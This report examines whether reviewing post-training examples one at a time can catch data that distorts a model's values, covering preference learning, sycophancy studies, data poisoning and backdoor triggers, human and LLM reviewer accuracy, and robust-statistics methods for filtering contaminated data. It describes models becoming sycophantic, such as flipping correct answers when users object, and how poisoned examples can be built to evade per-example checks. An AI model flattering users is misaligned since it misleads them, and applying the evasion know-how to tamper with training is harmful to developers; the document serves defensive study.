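# Can reviewing training examples one at a time catch data that distorts a model's values?

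## How can a dataset be wrong when no example in it is?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by estimating which words are likely to come next. In pretraining, the model first learns from a vast and varied collection of text. In post-training, developers then use much smaller and more carefully chosen datasets to turn it into an assistant that follows instructions, declines some requests and keeps a certain tone. A model picks up much of its character from these smaller datasets, so developers check them, largely by having a person or another model judge one example at a time. In this report, "per-example review" refers to this practice.

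In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Syla and Li (2026) write that people commonly find out what a dataset teaches by inspecting single datapoints, or by showing a small batch to an LLM and asking what traits the batch expresses. They warn that a dataset's effect may not be visible in isolated examples.

### From demonstrations to preferences

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. In its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning, each example is a prompt paired with a response worth imitating. Training makes these responses more probable by adjusting the model's parameters to maximise the sum, over all the examples, of the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each response. Each example has a small influence, and the model changes according to their combined effect. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022),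 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Datasets have since grown much larger. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a model whose training data anyone can download, lists 2.15 million prompts for this stage of its chat version.

Demonstrations are laborious to write and many requests have no single right answer, so it is often easier to judge which of two answers is better. Preference data consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer in each pair labelled. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The Olmo 3 team assembled about 260,000 pairs, and for roughly half of them nobody compared the answers. The team took the preferred answer from a large model and the rejected one from a much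 smaller model of the same family, assuming that the large model writes better answers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged most of the other pairs.

A reward model is trained on preference data to score answers. Developers usually assume that the probability of a labeller preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the answers' scores: P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. Developers fit the scores to the labels, then have the language model write new answers and adjust it to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This last step is reinforcement learning, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

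Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same objective but needs no separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the score of an answer can be calculated from the language model itself. The score of an answer y is β log(p(y)/p₀(y)), plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. Here p is the probability the model now gives to y, p₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, and β controls how far the model may move. Putting this score into the formula above turns preference learning into a single fitting problem. Training on each pair raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, more strongly when the model still ranks the two the wrong way round.

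People are involved at several points in this process, usually looking at one item at a time. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test, and gave them detailed written instructions. When evaluating outputs, the contractors also rated overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer made things up, contained violent content or gave harmful advice. The Olmo 3 team relied more on automatic filters, which removed examples with unclear licences, unfinished reasoning, failed code tests or excessive repetition. It also used GPT-4.1 as an LLM judge, meaning a language model that rates or filters examples. The team did test whole mixtures of data by training on them and comparing benchmark scores. But a mixture could make the model a flatterer without changing those scores, though they would probably fall if it made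 the model worse at arithmetic.

### Three definitions

An example is individually plausible if a careful reviewer who saw only that example would accept it. Careful reviewers can disagree. In Ouyang and colleagues' project, trained labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so two screened people with the same instructions chose differently in more than a quarter of cases. It would be odd to blame a mistake for every disagreement. Preference data therefore contain many labels that could reasonably have gone the other way.

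A disposition is a stable tendency in how a model responds across many situations, such as flattery or caution. Here, "values" means dispositions that involve judgements of better and worse. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a research post on how such tendencies change during post-training, uses the word in a similar way. It ranks 265 values by how often each one won in a test of more than 40,000 queries, each an implicit choice between two values. A single reply would have shown very little about the model's dispositions, since even a cautious model is sometimes bold.

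Aggregate distortion is an unwanted change in a model's behaviour that is caused by the dataset as a whole and can't be attributed to any one unacceptable example. A page of bomb-making instructions in a dataset is a different and easier problem, because a reviewer who reads the page can remove it. The term refers to the change in the model, not to an imbalance in the data, and whether a given imbalance causes such a change is an empirical question.

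### A dataset that splits 52 to 48

Suppose a developer collects 10,000 comparisons in which a user asks for help with a cover letter. In each, both answers suggest the same corrections equally clearly, but one opens by telling the user how impressive the draft already is. Some people like the encouragement and others find it a waste of time, so either choice is defensible. Suppose also that honest labellers would split evenly, choosing the flattering answer 5,000 times. In the dataset the developer receives, the flattering answer is preferred 5,200 times.

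None of the 10,000 labels is an error. Each comparison, read alone, shows a choice that an honest person makes half the time. But the flattering answer wins 52% of the comparisons, which a simple count over the whole dataset would show. If the two kinds of answer don't differ in any other way, a reward model that fits these labels will score the flattering one higher by log(0.52/0.48), or about 0.08. That difference is small, but later training can magnify it.

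The example is tidier than real data, but the size of its skew is realistic. Several groups have looked in preference data for the causes of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users when it should not. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had an LLM grade how strongly answers in three human preference datasets validated what the user had said. Ties were the most common result in all three. In Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries, the more validating answer won 15.8% of all comparisons and lost 14.3%, a split of about 52.5 to 47.5 excluding ties. In the other two datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and the public voting site Chatbot Arena, the same calculation gives about 59 to 41.

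These real splits are harder to interpret than the imaginary one because users are often right, and an answer that confirms a correct claim deserves to win. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that much of the lean came from such cases. On moral and interpersonal claims that their grader marked as invalid, the more validating answer led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment. The cover-letter example assumes that the correct split is 50/50, but with real data somebody has to decide what the split should have been, and no single comparison contains that information.

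### Where a tilt comes from

One possible cause is data poisoning, which means deliberately altering training data to change what a model learns. A dishonest contractor who wanted a more flattering model could get one by settling some of the close calls in favor of flattery, without writing anything objectionable. Outsiders have opportunities to do this because developers rarely produce all their data themselves. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes post-training as a sequence of stages, each of which draws on potentially untrusted sources.

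A bias that honest labellers share can also tilt a dataset. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define such a bias using prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and pairs of answers in which one agrees with the user and the other corrects the mistake. The bias is the average, over such pairs, of the log-odds that the population of labellers prefers the agreeing answer. Because it is a property of the population, no individual label shows it. They suggest two reasons why it might be positive. Agreement feels supportive and saves face, even to a labeller who knows better, and a labeller who shares the user's misconception will take the wrong answer for the right one. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be worst where the people who write the prompts also label the answers, but this is still a conjecture. *Rater State Bias in RLHF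 Preference Data* (2026) suggests another possible cause, a temporary change in the labeller's own state.

A rule for selecting data can be biased, just as people can. LLM judges tend to prefer longer answers, according to *Olmo 3*, and user ratings can favour agreeable ones. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. The update included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the early assessment that several changes to the training process, each of which "had looked beneficial individually", may together have made the model sycophantic. A similar problem can arise with training examples that each look fine when reviewed alone.

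Accidental correlation is perhaps the hardest cause to anticipate. The labels may be entirely right about quality, but the better answers also tend to have an unwanted trait. Larger models write better answers and also longer ones, so a rule that always prefers the larger model's answer also rewards length. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a less visible case in the same Olmo 3 data. They measured how often a model that had answered a factual question correctly would switch to a wrong answer when the user objected. The rate rose from 12% before DPO to 32% after it. The large model that wrote many of the preferred answers switches 22.5 times as often as the small model that wrote the rejected ones. Yet an LLM judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4%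 of rejected ones, so a count of visible agreement would have suggested, if anything, that training on the pairs would reduce it.

### One difficulty, several remedies

A reviewer sees a prompt, two answers and a label. Every kind of comparison in the 52/48 dataset also occurs in a 50/50 dataset, only in a different proportion, so a reviewer who would accept a comparison in the balanced dataset has no reason to reject it in the tilted one. This is true whether a saboteur chose the label, a well-meaning person who likes compliments chose it, or the flattering answer won because it came from the better model.

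A stricter reviewer would not do better. Removing every comparison in which the flattering answer was chosen would leave 4,800 comparisons, all favoring the plain answer, and the dataset would then teach a model to avoid any word of encouragement. Deleting 400 of the flattering choices at random would restore the balance, but a reviewer who sees only single examples can't work out that number, because it depends on a count across the whole dataset and a view about what that count should have been.

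How a developer should repair the data depends on the cause. If someone sabotaged the labels, it makes sense to trace where the labels came from, drop the suspect source and have other people relabel those comparisons. If the labelers share a bias, new labels from the same kind of people under the same instructions won't remove it; they only make the estimate of the biased preference more precise. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend changing who labels and how developers sample the data, then reweighting the categories in which users most need correction. Shapira and colleagues think removing human bias at the source is often infeasible, and propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward. If the problem is an accidental correlation, the natural step is to break it, and Blank and colleagues suggest taking preferred and rejected answers from models that are about equally sycophantic.

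Some remedies address more than one cause. The excess length in the Olmo 3 data came from both the judge's preference for longer answers and the tendency of larger models to write them. The team addressed both by limiting the difference in length between the two answers to 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) in the chat and multi-turn data. The limit applied to length directly, so it didn't depend on what had caused the excess. But the team already knew to measure length, and with an unfamiliar disposition a developer may not know what to measure.

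The cover letters therefore raise three questions. How much can such data change a model when each example contributes so little? Could anyone notice the problem, either from individual examples or from the dataset as a whole? And if reading examples one at a time is not enough, what else could a developer do before, during or after training?

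## What do reviewers catch when they read examples one at a time?

Reading examples one at a time works best when the fault is in the example itself. A reviewer who finds a threat, a wrong date or a strange string of characters can reject the example without seeing the rest of the dataset.

### Faults that show in a single example

People agree well about overt harm. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked labellers whether short passages of fiction included an injury. According to *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), labellers disagreed on 0.39% of ordinary passages and on 10.2% of adversarial ones, which were meant to fool a classifier. The first rate is low partly because injuries were rare in the ordinary passages, so two labellers who always answered "no" would have agreed every time. The second rate is still low compared with disagreement in preference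 data.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, gave 416 people a range of tasks that resemble safety oversight. On detailed plans that would be unsafe for an AI agent to carry out, the most common answer among three raters was right 89.7% of the time. Across all 3,957 items, people scored 62.5% and an AI model scored 65.3%, but the team had deliberately picked tasks that are hard for models.

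Factual errors are harder to catch because a false sentence can read as smoothly as a true one. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) asked people who could use the web to check 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's answers. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, a majority vote was right 80.6% of the time, and an AI model with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time. Raters from the same pool later improved to 82.7% with practice, so some of the early errors came from inexperience.

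A backdoor is a behaviour that a model learns to show only when its input contains a particular trigger, and a crude trigger is easy to spot. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that an LLM judge flagged every example containing a made-up trigger word and 6% of the examples without it. The judge had first looked over 1,000 samples for suspicious themes, so this was not strictly per-example review, but the word is just as visible to a reviewer who reads only one example.

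The most careful measurement of how well people spot tampered data comes from images. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) gave 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies 1,000 small labelled pictures each, 100 of which the researchers had altered. Inspectors caught 92% of the alterations that changed only the label, but fewer than 14% of those that subtly changed the picture and left a correct label. They also flagged about 9% of the clean pictures, so they flagged subtly altered pictures only a little more often than clean ones.

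There is less evidence for insecure code. A competent programmer who looks for a missing password check can find it in the example, but it is hard to find measurements of how often people do so when reviewing training data. Jain and colleagues mention earlier work on CriticGPT, an OpenAI model trained to find bugs in code. CriticGPT did better than individual people, and people working with it did no better than it did alone.

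### Why a changed label looks like an ordinary disagreement

Preference labels don't have faults of this kind for a reviewer to find. In Ouyang and colleagues' project, two trained labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, and most later measurements show no better agreement. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual labels behind two public datasets. They set aside pairs on which nobody felt strongly, and still found labellers preferring different answers on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

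Few of these disagreements were careless mistakes. Zhang and colleagues read a sample of them and traced over 75% to causes such as the length or complexity of an answer, or a vague prompt. In one example, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other was 53, and neither is objectively better.

Experts often disagree too. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that two screened experts labelling the same MultiPref item disagreed 50.1% of the time. Among items where the two experts agreed with each other and the two ordinary crowdworkers did too, the experts and the crowdworkers chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. People are also not very consistent with themselves. In a small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 of their own comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time.

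Some of the inconsistency may come from how people read. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text on the screen and recorded which parts participants uncovered with the mouse. Participants often stopped before the end of an answer, especially one they later rejected. Their choices matched the dataset's original labels 59% of the time. Reading less was not associated with more disagreement in this study, but a reviewer who stops early could miss an alteration in an answer's last lines.

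Higher agreement is possible. Three PhD students who labelled pairs for *TaP* (2025) agreed nearly 80% of the time, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a kappa above 0.8 for a dataset of 40,476 samples. The HelpSteer3 team recruited labellers selectively, dropped weak labellers and outlying labels, and removed samples with high disagreement, so part of the higher agreement comes from discarding disputed cases.

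Labellers disagree with honest labels so often that a reversed label is hard to spot. Suppose someone reverses 100 labels, picked at random, in a dataset of 10,000. A second labeller then reviews the whole set, agreeing with honest labels at Ouyang and colleagues' rate of 72.6%. The second labeller will dispute about 73 of the reversed labels but also about 2,713 honest ones, so fewer than 3% of the disputed labels will be reversed ones.

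Having more people label each pair would help here, because a label reversed at random often contradicts a clear majority, but it would not help against a saboteur who reverses labels only on pairs that divide people evenly. A second labeller would dispute half of those labels whether or not they had been reversed, so disputes can't reveal the tampering. The same is true of the cover letters in the 52/48 dataset.

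Removing labellers who seem unreliable isn't harmless either. It may well improve the data, but it also changes what a model learns from it. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dropped the most inconsistent labellers from a dataset and found that the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. Those labellers leaned in one direction, so their errors did not cancel out.

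### Reviewing with a model's help

LLM judges can read far more than people can, and they agree with one another more often, over 90% of the time in *TaP*. That agreement is evidence of accuracy only if the judges don't share the same mistake. Their verdicts can also be inconsistent. Jha tested three judges, all open-weight models small enough to run on one workstation, and they reversed their preference on 24% to 45% of items when Jha swapped the order of the two answers. When Jha changed only the required reply format for one judge, it gave the same verdict on just 47.2% of items.

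People and models make different mistakes, which is a reason to combine them. In Shi and colleagues' tests, unaided people were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of all items. The tests also included two kinds of help from the model. In one, it offered three possible answers with reasons, and in the other, it split the task into parts and filled in most of them. On questions the model got wrong, people's accuracy was about 36% without help and 21% or 22% with it. On the unsafe plans, their accuracy was 89.7% without help, 81.2% with the list of answers, and 84.9% with the divided task. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish that the help caused the change.

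Jain and colleagues had more success giving raters limited help from a model. Raters who saw only the evidence the model had collected, without its verdict or reasoning, improved from 69.3% to 73.3% on the sentences about which the model was least sure. Using the model's answers where it was confident and these raters' majority vote elsewhere gave 91.3% over the whole set, the best result in the study. Raters who saw the model's verdict and reasoning followed the verdict too readily when it was wrong. Among more practised raters, seeing the evidence alone made no difference, and seeing the verdict and reasoning made their results worse. The risk for data review is that a person becomes less likely to object to an altered example if an AI assistant has labelled it ordinary.

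The common practice of having a classifier choose which examples people review has a similar effect. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) used a safety classifier to screen more than 40,000 examples, and people checked the fewer than 200 it flagged. This is an efficient way to find material in a known category of harm, but the people correct only the classifier's false alarms because they never see the examples it missed.

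### What it costs to read everything

Reviewing one million examples at a minute each would take about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. A minute is a modest estimate. In de Langis and colleagues' study, the pairs averaged 356 words including the prompt, and participants spent roughly a third of a second per word on the answers, or about a minute and a half per pair, though having to uncover the text with a mouse slowed them down. Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers checked between 13 and 25 sentences an hour. At that pace, a million examples would take 40,000 to 77,000 hours even if each were only one sentence long.

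Real datasets are this large. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) counts about 2.4 million fine-tuning examples and preference pairs combined for the chat version of Olmo 3, which would take about 40,200 hours to read. For its predecessor, OLMo 2, *OLMo-Detect* (2026) counts 939,344 fine-tuning prompts, and *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports 378,301 preference pairs for the smallest version. An Arabic–English model described in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) was trained on about 2.94 million instruction pairs and 195,000 preference pairs.

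These figures make complete human review slow, but a large AI company could afford to have every example read once. De Langis and colleagues paid participants $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs. At 30 cents a pair, reading a million pairs once costs $300,000, and the cost rises with every extra opinion per example and every new version of the dataset. A stronger objection than cost is that reviewers skip the ends of answers and disagree with their own earlier choices.

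### What a sample can find

Most developers who read their data will therefore read a sample. If 0.1% of the examples in a dataset are altered, a reviewer who reads 1,000 at random has a 63% chance of seeing at least one altered example and a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of seeing none. A share of 0.1% is realistic for a small contribution. The Arabic–English model's developers added about 2,800 instruction pairs of their own, just under 0.1% of the total.

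But seeing an altered example is not the same as recognising it. If ε is the altered share, r the chance that the reader recognises an altered example, and n the number read, then the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − εr)^n.

Suppose 1,000 of a million training examples have been altered. A reader who recognises every altered example has a 63% chance of catching at least one in a random sample of 1,000. If the reader recognises only 5% of them (r = 5%), that chance drops to about 5%. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, the first reader needs to read about 3,000 examples and the second about 60,000, which would take 1,000 hours at a minute each. Catching one would alert the second reader to the problem, but even after reading all million examples, they would find only about 50 of the altered ones and leave about 950 in the data.

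False alarms are a further problem. A reviewer who flagged clean examples as often as Zeng and colleagues' inspectors did would flag about 90 of them in a sample of 1,000. The sample would contain one altered example on average, and the reviewer would probably miss it. Someone would then have to investigate about 90 flags without knowing whether any of them was correct.

The formula assumes that altered examples are scattered evenly, and a developer can do much better when they are not. Suppose they all come from one supplier, who provides 1% of the data and has altered a tenth of it. A reviewer who catches only 5% of the altered examples they read would still have a 99% chance of catching at least one after reading 1,000 examples from that supplier. This is a good reason to record where each example came from and to sample every source separately. Separate sampling doesn't help when reviewers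 flag altered examples no more often than honest ones. With a larger sample of cover-letter comparisons, the reviewer would only approve more defensible choices, unless somebody counted them.

### Nobody seems to have tested the reviewers

The 5% in this calculation is an assumption. Apart from a few very small tests, no study appears to have measured how often people recognise altered examples in the kind of text that trains AI assistants. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) found in *Fundamental limitations in pointwise defences of LLM finetuning APIs* that checks on individual examples failed. Draganov and colleagues found the same, even when they had told the judge about the attack. They thought their examples looked harmless, but they did not formally test human reviewers.

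Such tests take effort, which may be why they are rare. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) notes that human labels for altered examples are hard to collect, so researchers instead limit how perceptible the change is. In a pilot for *SteganoBackdoor* (2025), six PhD students looked through 100 short sentences, one of which had been altered, and two students found it. The researchers draw no conclusions from such a small test. For *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023), three experienced software engineers tried to tell altered code from normal code and could not. Zeng and colleagues' study is much larger, but its numbers can't simply be applied to text, because a blurred pixel is so different from a flattering sentence.

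If there is no larger study, a developer that uses human review as a safeguard can't know what share of altered examples it would stop. We also can't assume that it would stop none, because unaided people were right on more than a third of the questions that Shi and colleagues' model got wrong, and they may notice wording that an LLM judge misses.

The missing experiment would not be expensive. Researchers could mix altered and unaltered training examples in known proportions, give them to professional labellers, and count how many altered examples they flag and how many unaltered ones they flag by mistake. If every example in a dataset is plausible on its own, a careful reviewer will by definition accept them all. The experiment would show how many of the examples people actually use to tamper with a model are that plausible.

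## How far can a small share of bad data move an estimate?

If some bad examples get past the reviewers, the damage depends on how far those examples can shift the result of training. Statisticians have studied a simpler version of this problem since the 1960s, in a field called robust statistics. They work with an average or another estimate calculated from a list of numbers, and can often prove how far a given share of bad data can move it.

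### One bad number among many

Peter Huber, one of the founders of the field, proposed a model of contaminated data that is still standard. Chen, Gao and Ren (2017), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, write it as a mixture of two distributions:

(1 − ε)P + εQ.

A share ε of the data, called the contamination rate, comes from Q, which can be any distribution. The rest comes from P, the distribution the analyst wants to learn about, and nothing marks which points came from Q. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) allows a stronger opponent, who looks at the whole clean sample and then replaces a share ε of it with anything. A contractor who picks out close calls and settles them in favour of flattery is an opponent of this kind.

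The numbers 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 have a mean and median of 6. If someone types the last one as 8,000, the mean rises to 1,604.4 but the median is still 6. The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of bad data that can push it arbitrarily far from the truth. A single bad point can do this to a mean, however large the dataset, so the mean's breakdown point is effectively zero, while the median's is one half.

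The influence function describes how a very small amount of contamination affects an estimate. To calculate it, the analyst moves a tiny share t of the data to a single value x, measures how far the estimate shifts, and divides the shift by t. For a mean, the influence function is x minus the mean, which grows without limit as x moves away from the mean. For the median of a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), it is about 1.25 or -1.25, however extreme x is.

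Maximum bias is the furthest that a given share of bad data can move an estimate. The worst case for a median puts all the bad points on one side, say far to the right. Half of all the data must still lie below the median m, and all of that half is clean, so

(1 − ε)Φ(m) = 1/2,

where Φ(m) is the share of the clean distribution below m. With a standard normal and ε = 5%, Φ(m) is 0.526 and m is 0.066. The median therefore moves by at most 0.066 standard deviations, even if the bad points lie millions of units away. The limit rises to 0.14 at 10% contamination, 0.43 at 25% and 0.97 at 40%, and disappears at 50%.

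No other estimate is guaranteed to have an error below 0.066 here. Two normal distributions whose means are 0.132 apart overlap so much that an opponent who controls 5% of the data can make the resulting mixtures identical by adding to each distribution what the other has in excess. An analyst who sees only the mixture can't tell which mean is the true one, so any estimate will be off by at least 0.066 in one of the two cases. Diakonikolas and Kane use this argument to show that an error of order ε is unavoidable in any number of dimensions. More data from the same mixture reduces random error but not this error.

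### What review changes

A reviewer who rejects anything strange limits how far each accepted point can lie from the rest. If the limit is c, a share ε of bad points can move the mean by at most about εc. Suppose the good data follow a standard normal distribution and the reviewer rejects everything more than 3 standard deviations from the centre. If 5% of the accepted points are bad and all lie at the same limit, the mean moves by 0.15. This is more than twice the median's worst case but far less than 1,604.

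Such a limit prevents breakdown, because the mean cannot leave the range the reviewer allows even if every accepted point is bad. The remaining danger is maximum bias, which is how far many bad points, each just inside the limit, can together shift the mean.

Preference labels have a built-in limit of this kind. Each label counts as 0 or 1 towards the share of comparisons that the flattering answer wins, so reversing 2% of the labels moves that share by at most two percentage points. Reversing 200 of 10,000 labels could therefore turn a 50/50 split into the 52/48 split of the cover letters. Lecué and Lerasle (2017), in *Robust machine learning by median-of-means*, give a similar result for programs that sort items into two classes. If each mistake counts as 1 and each correct answer as 0, a share ε of bad examples changes the measured error rate by at most 2ε. But they point out that training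 programs rarely minimise this count directly, because the computation is too hard. The error measures that programs use instead usually have no upper limit, so a single extreme example can spoil the result.

A tighter limit reduces the bias but rejects more honest points. To bring the mean's worst-case bias down to the median's 0.066, the reviewer would have to reject everything beyond 1.32 standard deviations, including about 19% of the honest points. The reviewer also needs an accurate idea of the centre. *Entangled Mean Estimation in High-Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that rejects points far from a rough first estimate. This biases the surviving points towards that estimate, so the method has to correct for it. A reviewer who already thinks of flattery as normal would likewise reject too many blunt answers.

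### Ten thousand dimensions

So far each data point has been one number. A training example varies in many ways, such as its tone, its vocabulary and how much it hedges, so it is better represented as a point with thousands of coordinates. Suppose there are 10,000 coordinates, and in honest data each one independently follows a standard normal distribution. A point's distance from the centre is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Each square averages 1, so a typical distance is √10,000, or 100. Almost every honest point lies between 98 and 102 from the centre.

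A reviewer who rejects points at unusual distances from the centre must therefore accept points at a distance of 100. Suppose 1% of the points are bad, and all of them lie 100 from the centre in the same direction. Each is at a normal distance, but together they move the mean by 0.01 × 100 = 1, which is one standard deviation. Diakonikolas and Kane show that, in general, a fraction ε of bad points at normal distances can move the mean by about ε√d in d dimensions.

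Checking each coordinate separately would not help. If every coordinate of a bad point is either 1 or −1, its length is exactly 100 and no single coordinate is unusual. The opponent can do better still by reusing one honest point and blending it with fresh random noise each time, so that a search for duplicates finds no exact copies. Proportions of 0.9 to 0.44 keep the length at about 100. Someone who sees only one of these blends cannot tell it from an honest point, because it has exactly the same distribution. If 1% of the data consists of such blends, the mean still moves by about 0.9.

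The bad points are unusual only in that they share a direction. If they pointed in random directions, they would mostly cancel out, and 10,000 of them in a dataset of a million would move the mean by only about 0.01. When they share a direction, the variance of the data along it (the average squared distance from the mean) rises from 1 to about 100. A reviewer who knew the direction in advance could identify every bad point individually, since good points rarely lie more than 4 from the centre along any given direction. The Olmo 3 team, for example, knew to measure length. A reviewer who doesn't know the direction can detect the increased variance only through a calculation over the whole dataset.

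Taking a median instead of a mean does not solve the problem. The most obvious method is to take the median of each coordinate separately. With 1% contamination, each of these medians can be off by about 0.013. If all 10,000 are off by that much, the estimate is off by a distance of 1.27, which is worse than the mean did with the same bad points. Chen and colleagues prove that this method's error grows with the square root of the number of coordinates. *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) shows that the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data points, has the same weakness.

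The Tukey median, an older method, does work in principle. It scores each candidate centre by considering every flat surface through that point that cuts the data in two, and finding the smallest share of the data that ever falls on one side. The median is the candidate with the highest score. Chen and colleagues prove that, given enough normally distributed data and a contaminated share ε below 20%, its error is of order ε in any number of dimensions. But computing it requires checking every direction, and nobody knows a fast way to do that in general. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) calls this a "striking tension" between robustness and efficient computation.

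### Searching for the shared direction

In 2016 two groups found fast methods that avoid most of this damage. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) gave the first whose error does not depend on the number of dimensions. It uses the fact that bad points that shift the mean a lot always add a lot of variance too. If a share ε of the points moves the mean by δ in some direction, those points must lie an average of δ/ε from the true mean in that direction. This adds at least ε(δ/ε)², or δ²/ε, to the variance in that direction. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 1, δ²/ε is 100, as in the example.

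The filtering algorithm uses this as follows:

1. Discard points that are obviously too far from the rest.
2. Calculate the variance in every direction at once, using the covariance matrix (a table of how the coordinates vary together), and find the direction in which it is largest.
3. If that variance is close to what clean data would show, stop and report the mean.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the mean along that direction. Find a distance beyond which there are many more points than clean data would produce, and remove the points beyond it.
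5. Go back to step 2 with the points that are left.

In a dataset of a million points, one round would remove the 1% of bad points in the example, because they lie at 100 along the suspicious direction and the good points all lie within about 5 of the centre. A cleverer opponent would keep the variance low. In a clean sample of this size, the largest variance would be about 1.2 by chance, so an opponent might try to add 0.2 without being noticed. The bad points could then lie no more than about 4.5 from the centre in their shared direction, and they would move the mean by less than 0.05.

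The algorithm may leave some bad points in the data and discard some good ones. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that removing every bad point may be impossible, since bad points in random directions can look exactly like good ones, and unnecessary, since such points do little harm. The version for normally distributed data guarantees that at least two thirds of the points it discards in each round are bad. That is enough for estimating the mean, but it doesn't prove that any particular discarded example is bad.

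Lai and colleagues found a different method at about the same time. They noticed that the direction with the largest variance may not be the one in which the mean has shifted. An opponent can place a few bad points on opposite sides of the centre along one line, which raises the variance there without moving the mean, and use other bad points to shift the mean along another line. Their algorithm therefore discards distant points and splits the directions into a lower-variance half and a higher-variance half. Bad points can't have moved the mean far in the lower-variance half, so the algorithm uses the ordinary mean there. It repeats the procedure on the other half until one dimension is left, where it uses the median. With 10,000 dimensions this takes about 14 rounds. Their program processed 5,000 points in 500 dimensions in a couple of seconds on a laptop.

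The table compares the worst-case errors, leaving out constant factors and the random error that comes from limited data.

| Estimate | Worst error grows like | ε = 1%, d = 10,000 | Fast to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, after discarding distant points | ε√d | 1 | Yes |
| Median of each coordinate | ε√d | 1 | Yes |
| Tukey median | ε | 0.01 | No |
| Repeated halving (Lai and colleagues) | ε√(log d) | 0.03 | Yes |
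| Filtering, normal data with known variance | ε√(log(1/ε)) | 0.02 | Yes |
| Filtering, when only a limit on the variance is known | √ε | 0.1 | Yes |

The last two rows differ because they assume the analyst knows different things about the clean data. If the clean data are normal with a known variance, points far from the centre are rare, and a surplus of them is easy to recognise. If the analyst knows only that the standard deviation is at most σ in every direction, the clean data might include a few extreme points, and the guarantee weakens to about σ√ε. There is no guarantee without an assumption about the clean data. Diakonikolas and Kane give the example of a distribution whose mean depends entirely on a share ε of its points, all of which an opponent could replace.

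The guarantees also need a lot of data. For normally distributed data, they need roughly d/ε² points, which is 100 million in the example. Fewer points are enough if the analyst knows that the mean differs from zero in only a few coordinates, even without knowing which ones. With ten such coordinates, known fast methods need about 7 million points, again leaving out constants. In *High-Dimensional Statistics*, Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) regard it as a general lesson of their field that a large number of dimensions is rarely the real obstacle if the data have a simple structure that a method can use. They also list robust estimation among the problems where fast methods may do worse than the data would allow in principle.

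### When most of the data is bad

All these methods need clean data to be in the majority. If the clean share α is below one half, an opponent can build several clusters that each look like a complete clean dataset but have different centres. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, a 2025 paper on a related learning problem, gives the number of possible clusters as 1/α. With 10% clean data, there could be ten equally convincing clusters, and the data would not show which one is real.

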